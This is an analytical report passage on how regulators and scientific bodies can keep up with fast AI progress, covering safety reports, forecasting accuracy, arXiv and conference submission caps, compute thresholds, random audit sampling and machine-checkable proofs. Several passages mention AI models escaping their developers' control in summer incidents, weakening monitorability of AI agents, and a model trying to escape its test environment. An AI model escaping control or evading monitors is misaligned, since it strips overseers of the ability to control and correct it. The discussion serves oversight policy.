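The leaders of the International AI Safety Report soon decided that a yearly report was too slow and added shorter updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Between January and August 2025, the length of software and research tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, rose from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year. By autumn, a minister who relied on the January edition would have had a badly outdated picture of what AI could do.

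The two updates are dated 15 October and 25 November 2025 in the Australian government's copies (*First key update*, 2025; *Second key update*, 2025). The team has apparently published no update since the February 2026 edition.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) bases its trend report on its own tests. The first edition, published on 18 December 2025, covered two years of testing in areas such as hacking, biology and autonomous behaviour, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Until then AISI had tested more than 30 models but shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Officials may therefore have had good early warnings that outsiders never saw and can't now check. A second edition had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, though AISI publishes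 results on individual models and topics throughout the year.

The UN's scientific panel presented its July 2026 preliminary report to governments in Geneva within a week of publishing it. Its first full report is due in 2027, and the United Nations (2026) says the panel will also issue shorter briefs on particular themes.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) comes closer to real forecasting, for one kind of risk. Bengio and colleagues cite its assessment, made with 95% to 100% confidence, that AI will make cybercrime more effective by 2027. The title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) suggests that the forecast was right. But the forecast includes no estimate of how much AI will help criminals, so it is hard to get wrong and gives a hospital little idea of how much to spend on defence.

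### Publishing schedules and model releases

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (Linford, 2026) reported on 23 September that GPT-6 had followed about eleven weeks later, on the same day as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Eleven weeks is a generous estimate of the time between releases, since OpenAI's notable models of 2025 came out much more often than that.

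| Body | Experts | Time between main publications | Eleven-week release intervals in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, full editions | More than 100 contributors | About a year | About 5 |
| International AI Safety Report, with updates | The same | From 6 weeks to more than 9 months | From less than 1 to about 4 |
| AISI trend report | AISI's own staff | Nearly a year so far | More than 4 |
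| UN panel | 40 members | 6 to 18 months | 2 to 7 |
| EU panel | 60 members | No regular report; it can send an alert at any time | Not applicable |

The comparison is a little unfair to the slower bodies, because a description of a trend doesn't go out of date every time a company releases a model. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four to seven months, the newest systems can handle tasks three to eight times as long by the time a yearly report is replaced, but a reader who knows the trend can allow for that. A yearly report is therefore a reasonable way to explain a problem to a new minister, though it is too slow to warn anyone about a particular model.

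The three bodies also have people in common. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Charlotte Stix contributed to the report and sits on the EU panel. This overlap is understandable when so few people know the subject well, but it makes agreement between the bodies weaker evidence than it looks. All three may also miss the same developments.

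### The EU panel's alerts

The EU's scientific panel is the only one of these bodies whose warning has a defined legal effect. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. After an alert, the Commission can use its enforcement powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

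The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. Once the AI Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. If the panel wants the Commission to request information from a developer to help with one of the panel's tasks, a third of the members, or 20, have to agree.

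Thirty-one votes is a lot to require for an early warning, because early evidence is usually thin and only a few of the 60 members will be specialists in any one danger. The Commission's reason, that an alert can have serious consequences for a company, is fair. But the members who understand a new risk best may have to spend weeks persuading those who don't. They may also have to do it unpaid, because the regulation provides pay for tasks that the AI Office requests, not for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative.

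The panel also started late. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until its own powers took effect a year later. Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission didn't announce the members until 1 June 2026, so the panel had nobody to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

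Since then the panel has been active, but it has not yet acted early. The European Commission called a special meeting on 9 October to discuss models escaping their developers' control, more than two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their summer break-ins. The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from both companies, including one about whether any of the incidents had affected the EU. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, members were still working out the scope of their first projects, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission has not announced any alert.

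### How accurate were earlier scans?

Conservation has one of the longest records of horizon scanning. Ten years after their first global scan, members of the group behind it reviewed its 15 topics. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, and four had had little effect or had not emerged. That is a good result for an annual scan with a budget of £9,000, and it often spends less, though this presumably leaves out most of the experts' time.

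But the result doesn't show how many important problems the scan missed. To count those, someone would have to list the conservation problems that became important over the decade and check how many were in the scan. The scanners also graded their own work, and "moderate effects" is vague enough that they could have graded generously.

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) did count both kinds of error in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, a study of the National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the British health service about new medical technologies that might have a large impact. Three to five years after the predictions, experts judged which technologies had made a large impact. The centre's recall was 71%, its specificity 73% and its precision 14%.

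These rates fit a sample of about 120 technologies, of which only seven turned out to be important. The centre would have caught five, missed two and raised about 30 false alarms. With so few important technologies, the recall figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 36% to 92%).

When the centre predicted that a technology would not matter, it was right 98% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because if only seven in 120 mattered, dismissing every technology without looking would have been right 94% of the time. The centre was useful because it caught five that did matter, though it also raised about six false alarms for each one.

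Even that recall figure probably covers only technologies that the centre had noticed and assessed, so it would leave out any that nobody noticed. This problem matters more for a unit that scans for AI developments, because the most important surprises may be the ones nobody listed. One way to look for them would be to start from the summer's break-ins and search each body's earlier publications for a specific warning.

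Simpson and colleagues also point out that a warning can reduce the impact it predicts. If the health service restricts a doubtful treatment because of an alert, the treatment has little impact and the alert looks like a false alarm. The same would happen if a warning about AI-assisted hacking led companies to fix their software. Anyone who scores old warnings should therefore also record whether somebody acted on them, because a warning that didn't come true is clearly a false alarm only if everyone ignored it.

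Dates are hard to predict even with good information. Doos (2016) checked predictions of when new drugs would be licensed, and almost two-thirds of the 26 made in the last two years before licensing were accurate. Drugs go through a long, public series of trials before regulators license them, while an AI company can announce a new model the day it releases it.

These few studies are most of the available evidence. Researchers who catalogued 15 health forecasting studies noted that nobody had yet checked how accurate the forecasts were.

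### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record on other subjects, how well AI would do on several tests. The specialists gave an AI system an 8.6% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. In July 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard.

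One surprise proves little, since events with a probability of 2.3% sometimes happen. But on four questions about AI tests, the specialists had given an average probability of about 25% to the results that occurred, and the superforecasters about 10%. The four results aren't independent, since faster AI progress would raise all of them. Still, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters' skill at forecasting elections and wars didn't make up for knowing less about AI.

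More recent forecasts have also moved earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026) reports that Sentinel, which watches for global catastrophes, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

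The events haven't happened yet, so neither revision can be checked against an outcome. The new dates could be an overreaction. Outsiders can hardly check the AI Futures Project's main evidence, an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. But a revision this large shows that the earlier date was too uncertain to rely on heavily. An oversight body that planned in the summer for 2031 thought it had about five years to prepare, but by winter the same forecasters' new date left it about two.

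Specialists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) have also been surprised. AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has been doubling faster than before, and that recent models exceeded its earlier trend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that several properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected when it warned about this in May.

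A scanning unit should publish its errors, not just forecast faster progress, so that readers can see whether it is usually too slow and by how much. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, makes predictions every year and later grades them, which is a good habit. But his announcement of the latest edition lists three past predictions that came true and none that failed, so readers can't work out his success rate from it.

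### Will recorded incidents rise sixfold?

In January 2026 a group of forecasters predicted that the number of AI incidents recorded each year could be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. They fitted a statistical model to the AI Incident Database, gave extra weight to recent years, and let the growth rate change around 2021, when the count began to rise. They expected the sharpest growth in malicious use, misinformation and failures of AI systems.

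The forecast amounts to growth of 43% to 62% a year for five years. AIID's count grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025, so the forecast roughly continues the latest trend. At those rates, the count would rise from 362 incidents in 2025 to between about 2,200 and 4,000 in 2030.

When the forecasters trained the model on earlier years and tested it on 2022 to 2024, it didn't always beat a simple extension of the recent average, though it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. They then used the test errors to adjust the model's forecast ranges, so the ranges should fit those years better than future ones. The model also doesn't allow for growth levelling off, which will probably happen once most people and companies use AI.

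The larger difficulty is that the forecast is for the number of entries in a database. The forecasters note that one person compiled half of AIID's reports, so the trend could change if a single editor changed jobs. To record 2,200 to 4,000 incidents a year, the editors would have to write 180 to 330 entries a month, compared with about 60 in autumn 2026. Without funding for that work, the forecast could fail even if AI does eleven times as much harm. It could also quickly come true if AIID started to collect reports automatically, since the OECD's monitor already records about 3,900 incidents a year.

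So far the forecast looks roughly on course. By mid-November the editors had added about 500 incidents in 2026, and growth of 43% to 62% would give 520 to 590 for the full year. But many of the added incidents happened before 2026, so the additions overstate how many happened that year.

The forecast is most useful for planning the databases' own work, because editors who expect several times as many reports can start now on faster ways of sorting them. Regulators need other evidence to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

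### Do warnings lead to action?

Horizon-scanning units sometimes see developments early enough. In 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their newest models would help someone make a biological weapon, and they strengthened the safeguards although they had no proof that the models would. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus with a higher level of protection, that OpenAI did something similar for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that Google DeepMind added safeguards to one of its Gemini models.

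It helped that Anthropic, for one, had decided beforehand which abilities would require which protections, so nobody had to start debating what to do when the test results were unclear. The people who received the warning also worked for the company that could act on it, an advantage that outside scanning units lack.

A group of conservation experts drew up 100 priority questions for research. The *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* looked at how many review articles had dealt with each one since. Some questions that people still considered highly relevant had been the subject of relatively few reviews, and many of these were about freshwater ecosystems or whether conservation measures work. After ten years, publishing the list had not been enough to get these questions widely studied, and nobody in particular had the job of answering them.

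Governments seem to respond more readily to incidents than to forecasts. In September about twenty countries, with the EU's support, asked for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk, Commissioner Virkkunen cited the summer's incidents with AI agents when she argued for international rules. The scientific panels had been warning about AI since before those incidents. Their reports may have helped officials understand the incidents, but the reports' influence is hard to separate from that of the incidents themselves.

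### Does scanning help when its predictions fail?

Defenders of horizon scanning often say that its purpose is to prepare people rather than to predict accurately. They argue that people who have thought through several possible futures will respond better even to events they didn't foresee, because they know whom to call and have practised making decisions with poor information.

The EU panel gives some support to this. When the summer's break-ins happened, its members were already in place and had signed their confidentiality agreements, so they could help write questions for the companies even if nobody had forecast the break-ins. Recruiting them had taken almost a year from the first call for applicants. If the Commission had started recruiting in July 2026, the experts might have arrived in summer 2027.

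But the benefit came from having experts on call, which the Commission could have arranged with a list of names and signed contracts, without any scanning. Showing that scanning itself prepares people would require comparing how quickly an oversight body responds to problems its scans had flagged with how quickly it responds to problems they had not. No such comparison seems to exist for AI.

The defence that scanning prepares people even when its predictions are wrong is also too convenient, because it lets a unit claim success whatever happens. A unit could make the claim testable by recording with each warning who should do what differently and by when, then checking a year later whether they had done it. If nobody had, the scan didn't prepare anyone, even if the participants learned something from the discussion.

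The defence leaves out the work that false alarms create. At the British health centre's rate, a unit would raise about 35 warnings to catch five important developments. If each warning took one person two weeks to investigate, that would be about 70 weeks of work, or 14 for each important development. A regulator can justify this work when missing a development could be very damaging. It is harder to keep officials reading the warnings after most of the earlier ones have come to nothing.

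A scanning unit also needs access to early signs of risk. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee it, and that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A unit that scans papers, news and product launches will learn of those risks only after the company decides to publish them. The institute tests some models before release and may learn of risks sooner, but it depends on developers' cooperation. For the most advanced models, a limited right to see internal test results would probably give more warning than another panel of experts reading public sources.

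## Can rules reduce how much has to be examined?

Unlike better sorting and earlier warnings, rules can reduce the amount of AI output that reviewers have to examine. A preprint server or conference can limit what people submit, and a legislature can exempt models below a certain size. An oversight body can check only a sample. It can also ask for work in a form that takes less time to check, so the same staff can check more.

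### Limits on submissions

arXiv tightened its rules four times in a year. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped taking survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) explains. In January 2026 it changed the rule for newcomers. An email address at a research institution had been enough until then, but Library Learning Space (2026) reports that first-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.

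In May, Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced one-year bans for authors who leave unchecked AI output in a paper. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and a chatbot's note to fill in the real numbers. Since October, nobody may submit more than two papers a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers that a co-author submits don't, as theHigherGeometer (2026) points out on a social network for mathematicians.

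arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October despite the cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September; for comparison, growth of 40% a year is about 2.8% a month. One month is too short to show that the cap failed, since submissions might have risen even faster without it. But the cap only limits papers per submitter, so the total can still grow if more people submit. About 21,000 people submitting two papers each would be enough to reach October's total.

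How much the cap helps depends on who sends the bad papers. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich says good papers can wait days or weeks because a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality ones. If that is right, the cap may ease the moderators' work even while total submissions grow. Data & Society, a research institute, reported that an earlier surge, in September 2025, came mainly from new submitters. A monthly cap hardly affects someone who sends one bad paper, but the endorsement rule does affect new submitters. That rule came into force between the two accounts, so both could be accurate.

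Bans take a lot of staff time to enforce. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, raises this problem in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). One study estimated that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will reach arXiv every year, and staff have to judge each case and answer appeals. If 3,000 cases took two hours each, the work would occupy three or four people full time. Punishing only a few offenders would take less time, but the others would then have little reason to stop.

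arXiv uses software to find suspect papers. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that such tools don't stay useful for long, because AI changes and users react to whatever arXiv does. The ban also catches only carelessness. An author who checks the references and deletes the chatbot's notes can still submit an empty paper.

SocArXiv went further with its three-month pause on most papers about AI. One aim, Cohen says, was to encourage people to distribute such papers some other way. The pause presumably spared the moderators some work, but the server's total kept growing. In the 30 days to mid-February 2026 it accepted 355 new papers, an annual rate 37% higher than in 2025.

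STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make submitting more demanding. For 2027, it limits each author to five papers, publishes every submission under the authors' names and requires a video in which an author explains the work. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. They had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions.

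Submissions to STOC doubled despite its rules. Submissions to two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew by 50% and 66%, but their deadlines usually fall earlier in the year, when AI tools were weaker. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled to about 60,000. STOC's submissions might also have tripled without its rules, but one year of data isn't enough to tell.

The rules also create more material to examine. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the videos for 1,665 papers total between 555 and 830 hours. STOC's 99 committee members don't have to watch them all, and the organisers expect the videos to be most useful when someone suspects that the authors don't understand their own paper. Each member would still have about 17 papers to read if every paper had one reader, and about 50 if every paper had three.

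### Whom do the limits exclude?

Limits on submissions tend to favour people who are already established. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, lets each author submit up to 25 papers, but its *2027 Author Guidelines* allow only one if nobody on the team has had a paper accepted at a listed venue. This is a sensible way to share out reviewing, since experienced authors can review other people's papers in return. But a newcomer with two good ideas has to drop one or find a co-author who has had a paper accepted at one of those venues.

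arXiv's endorsement rule has a similar effect. An independent researcher complained to arXiv about it in January 2026, disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. According to *Open Letter* (2026), which gives only the researcher's side, arXiv replied that it could make no exceptions. In AI safety, many of the 2,000 or more people finishing fellowships in 2026 will be submitting for the first time. Most have a mentor who can endorse them, but someone who finds a dangerous flaw while working alone may not.

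The monthly cap of two papers per person is easier on teams than on individuals. According to the astronomy blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations are likely to get round it by taking turns to submit. Six co-authors can post twelve papers a month between them this way. STOC's call for papers makes the disparity worse, because it required authors to submit every paper to arXiv before the deadline of 2 November. One person could submit at most four between 1 October and the deadline, so a lone author with five papers would have had to start earlier or ask for an exception.

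arXiv's rule on surveys may hurt overseers the most. A good survey lets a regulator learn in an afternoon what 200 papers found, but peer review can delay it by months. arXiv adopted the rule because a chatbot can produce a plausible survey in minutes and moderators can't easily tell whether it is any good. A better rule would exempt surveys that state their search method and which papers they left out, since a moderator can check for that quickly.

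Avasthi objects to the whole approach because volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. That is true, but it was also true to a lesser extent before October, when papers waited in a queue. Boboris calls the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. If the cap is still in force in two years, Avasthi's objection will be much harder to answer.

### Computing-power thresholds

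Legislators limit how many AI models have to be examined by setting a threshold, usually based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to pose systemic risk.

A common estimate of the number for a language model is

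training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10^25 and is over.

The great advantage of such a threshold is that it takes almost no work to apply. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, and no regulator has to test the model first. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the threshold for these reasons, as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. It also recommends that regulators update the numbers and combine them with other measures.

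The filter now misses many of the models it was meant to catch. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than that.

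So California's threshold may cover Anthropic's biggest models but miss others that are nearly as capable. The EU's lower threshold probably still covers most of those others, though Kaplan doesn't say how far below 10^26 they were.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains why the measure has weakened. When the Act was drafted, 90% to 99% of the computing power went to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Using more computing power for pretraining reliably produced a more capable model. Developers now rely much more on other methods, including distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs. If a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then uses its outputs to train a small one with 5 × 10^24, the small model may learn many of the large one's skills. It would still fall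 below both thresholds if regulators counted only its own training.

Better training methods have the same effect. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in four years. It would then also fall below the EU's threshold, even though it would be just as dangerous.

Computing power is also getting cheaper, so more developers cross a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would be over the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A team that completes 17 three-week examinations a year would need between six and 18 years to test each of those models once. Raising the threshold would leave fewer models to examine but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

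backslashN worries about a further consequence, for international agreements. Some proposals assume that governments can find dangerous training by watching the largest computing clusters. If a leading model needs less computing power than expected, a smaller cluster that nobody watches might be enough.

### What could replace the threshold?

Kaplan's article responds to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and people often express it as perplexity. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexity. Loss reflects improvements in training methods as well as computing power, so an efficiently trained model can be recognized as capable even if its training run was small.

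Pachocki suggests that each company adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone. This is attractive because development would wait for oversight so, under the backlog rule, output couldn't arrive faster than overseers could examine it. The weakness is that each company would have to enforce the limits on itself, and its competitors might not do the same.

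Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at writing code and solving scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack. Kaplan therefore treats loss as a useful research tool with drawbacks that a complete system would have to make up for.

Regulators could instead use the results of capability tests, which are closer to what they care about. But a model would then have to be tested to decide whether it needs further testing, and the computing threshold was meant to avoid that work. The results would also be less reliable if the tests no longer measured capability well.

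Rules could also select companies, instead of models, for examination. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such numbers. These measures would cover unreleased models, and could also cover several small models that are dangerous mainly because a company uses thousands of copies of them.

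California hasn't settled which companies its law should cover. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices the state makes as it puts the law into practice. It would be sensible to keep a low computing threshold for simple duties, such as notifying the regulator that a model exists. More demanding duties could depend on test results, the number of users and how the developer uses the model internally. A company that trains a model with just under 10^26 operations would then still have to tell the regulator about it.

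### Checking a sample

Even with fewer arrivals, an oversight body may be able to examine only some of them. The simplest fair method is to choose at random. Suppose a share p of all items has a certain fault. The chance that one randomly chosen item doesn't have it is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all don't is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of finding at least one faulty item is

1 − (1 − p)^n

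If 2% of items have the fault, checking 50 items gives only a 64% chance of finding it. A 95% chance requires 149 checks, because the chance of missing the fault in n checks is 0.98^n, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 149.

| Share of items with the fault | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The formula doesn't include the total number of items. As long as the total is large, 149 checks work as well for ten million transcripts as for 10,000, so growth in AI output doesn't add work. At two hours each, the checks take one person seven or eight weeks.

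The checks give an auditor knowledge about the whole collection, but they don't find everything wrong with it. If 10,000 incident reports include 200 that leave out something important, an auditor who reads 149 at random will find about three of them. That is enough to show that the company's reports have a problem, but the other 197 or so remain undetected. If the auditor finds none, the fault rate is probably below 2%. That may be reassuring for clerical errors, but not at all for attempts by a model to escape its test environment.

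Weak tests increase the number of checks needed. If an examiner recognises a fault only half the time, a fault in 2% of outputs is as hard to find as one in 1% that is always recognised, and the number of checks needed rises from 149 to 299.

Random checks also save little when there are few items to check. If two of the 95 notable models of 2025 had a serious fault, evaluators would have to test 74 models for a 95% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones, so they might as well test all 95. Sampling is far more useful for the records a developer keeps about its models. Because the developer can't predict which records an auditor will open, it also has to keep all of them in order.

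Selecting reports by risk finds more faults for the same effort, provided the signs of risk are reliable. Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 reports are faulty. An auditor who checks 500 at random will find about ten of them. If the auditor instead uses signs of risk to pick 500 reports, and a fifth of those are faulty, the auditor will find 100. But the auditor learns nothing about the 9,500 reports that looked safe.

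### The vulnerability database

When the US National Vulnerability Database became overloaded, its staff began choosing which entries to work on by risk. The database lists publicly known software flaws, and staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) add details such as each flaw's severity and the products it affects. Until 2026, NIST tried to add these details, which it calls enrichment, to every entry, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*.

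Submissions to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year, according to NIST (2026). NIST's staff enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear a backlog that had built up since early 2024. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), NIST's Harold Booth told a conference in April, "Our ability to keep up is just not there."

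Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used, that affect federal systems, or that are in software the government considers critical, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). NIST still lists other flaws in its database but labels them "lowest priority". It also moved all backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

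NIST therefore cleared the backlog mostly by no longer promising to work through it. This is still an improvement, because a hospital's security team, for example, can now see that NIST has not analysed an entry and look into it themselves instead of waiting for details that may never come.

One of NIST's three criteria gives priority to flaws that attackers have already used. It reliably identifies dangerous flaws, but only after they have hurt somebody. The other two criteria depend on where the software runs, which NIST can know before anything goes wrong. An AI regulator could similarly give priority to models that hospitals, banks or government offices rely on, without waiting for an incident.

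NIST admits that its criteria may miss some flaws with a large impact, and it lets users ask by email for an entry to be enriched. These requests help only with flaws that a user has already recognised as important. NIST's announcement does not include a random check of the low-priority entries, though one would take little work. If staff examined 149 randomly chosen entries and found nothing serious, NIST could be fairly confident that serious flaws made up less than 2% of that group.

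NIST has also stopped routinely scoring the severity of a flaw when the organisation that submitted it has already done so. That organisation is often the software's maker, which may prefer a low score. The change saves work, but it relies on the kind of self-assessment that outside examiners are supposed to check.

AI adds to the load, though NIST doesn't name it as a cause and the growth began before AI was good at finding bugs. People use chatbots to write bug reports that sound expert but describe no real flaw. Volunteers on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were spending so much time on worthless reports that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's cash rewards for bug reports in January 2026. This removes much of the incentive to send bad reports, but it also means that people who find real flaws are no longer paid.

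AI models also find real flaws, and filtering out bad reports doesn't reduce the work these create. A developer has to fix each flaw, and someone at NIST may have to analyse it. Accurate reports improve security in the long run, but many of them arriving at once are harder to handle than bad ones because nobody can safely discard them.

### Output that is cheap to check

The most promising rule requires whoever produces the work to supply it in a form that a machine can check. Mathematicians can do this with Lean, a programming language for proofs. They write the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a small core program confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, and it works even if no one understands the proof. Lean's main library has more than 200,000 theorems, and computers can recheck all of them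 in hours.

Machine checking therefore keeps up with AI output where people couldn't. If an AI system produces 1,000 proofs overnight, a few computers can reject the wrong ones by the next day, whereas human referees might need months for a single long proof.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the author claims. This takes care, because Lean follows conventions that can surprise a reader. In its standard library, dividing a number by zero gives zero, and subtracting five from three gives zero if both are natural numbers. A careless translation of a conjecture might be true only because of such a convention, and mathematicians would then learn nothing about the original question from a valid proof. But an expert may need only an hour or a day to read a statement and its definitions, even when the proof fills thousands of lines.

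Informal checking by AI is a weaker substitute. Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes an optional tool that looks for gaps in a paper's mathematics before the committee sees it. The tool can raise false alarms, for example when a proof relies on a result that everyone in the field knows but nobody has written down. It is useful to authors because they can ignore false alarms, but a committee couldn't accept a paper just because the tool found nothing wrong. Even with a Lean proof, the committee would still have to decide whether the result is interesting, which is a large part of its work.

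Code is harder to check automatically than proofs but easier than ordinary papers. Programmers can write automatic tests, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, so another programmer usually reviews each change as well. A firm's developers might use AI to double the number of changes they propose without raising the share that the firm later reverses.

A steady reversal rate would ease fears that AI-assisted code is much worse, but if the number of changes doubled, the number of reversals would double too. At a rate of 2%, a team that used to reverse two changes a month out of 100 would reverse four out of 200. The rate also includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A security hole can sit in a program for years before anyone finds it, so a steady rate wouldn't prove that review had kept pace with the code.

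No tool can check safety claims the way Lean checks mathematical proofs. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a formal statement, because "deceive" has no agreed mathematical definition and nobody can list every situation the model will meet. More computing power wouldn't have settled METR's doubts about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat that assessment without the redacted evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

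Software can quickly check some of the facts behind a safety claim. A developer can give an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of its logs each day, a short code that will no longer match the logs if anyone alters a single character. The auditor can then confirm in seconds that the logs haven't changed since that day. Software can also confirm that a monitor was running during every test, or that the published results include every test the company registered in advance. Lawmakers could require these checks now, which would leave auditors more time to judge whether the tests were the right ones, something software can't do.
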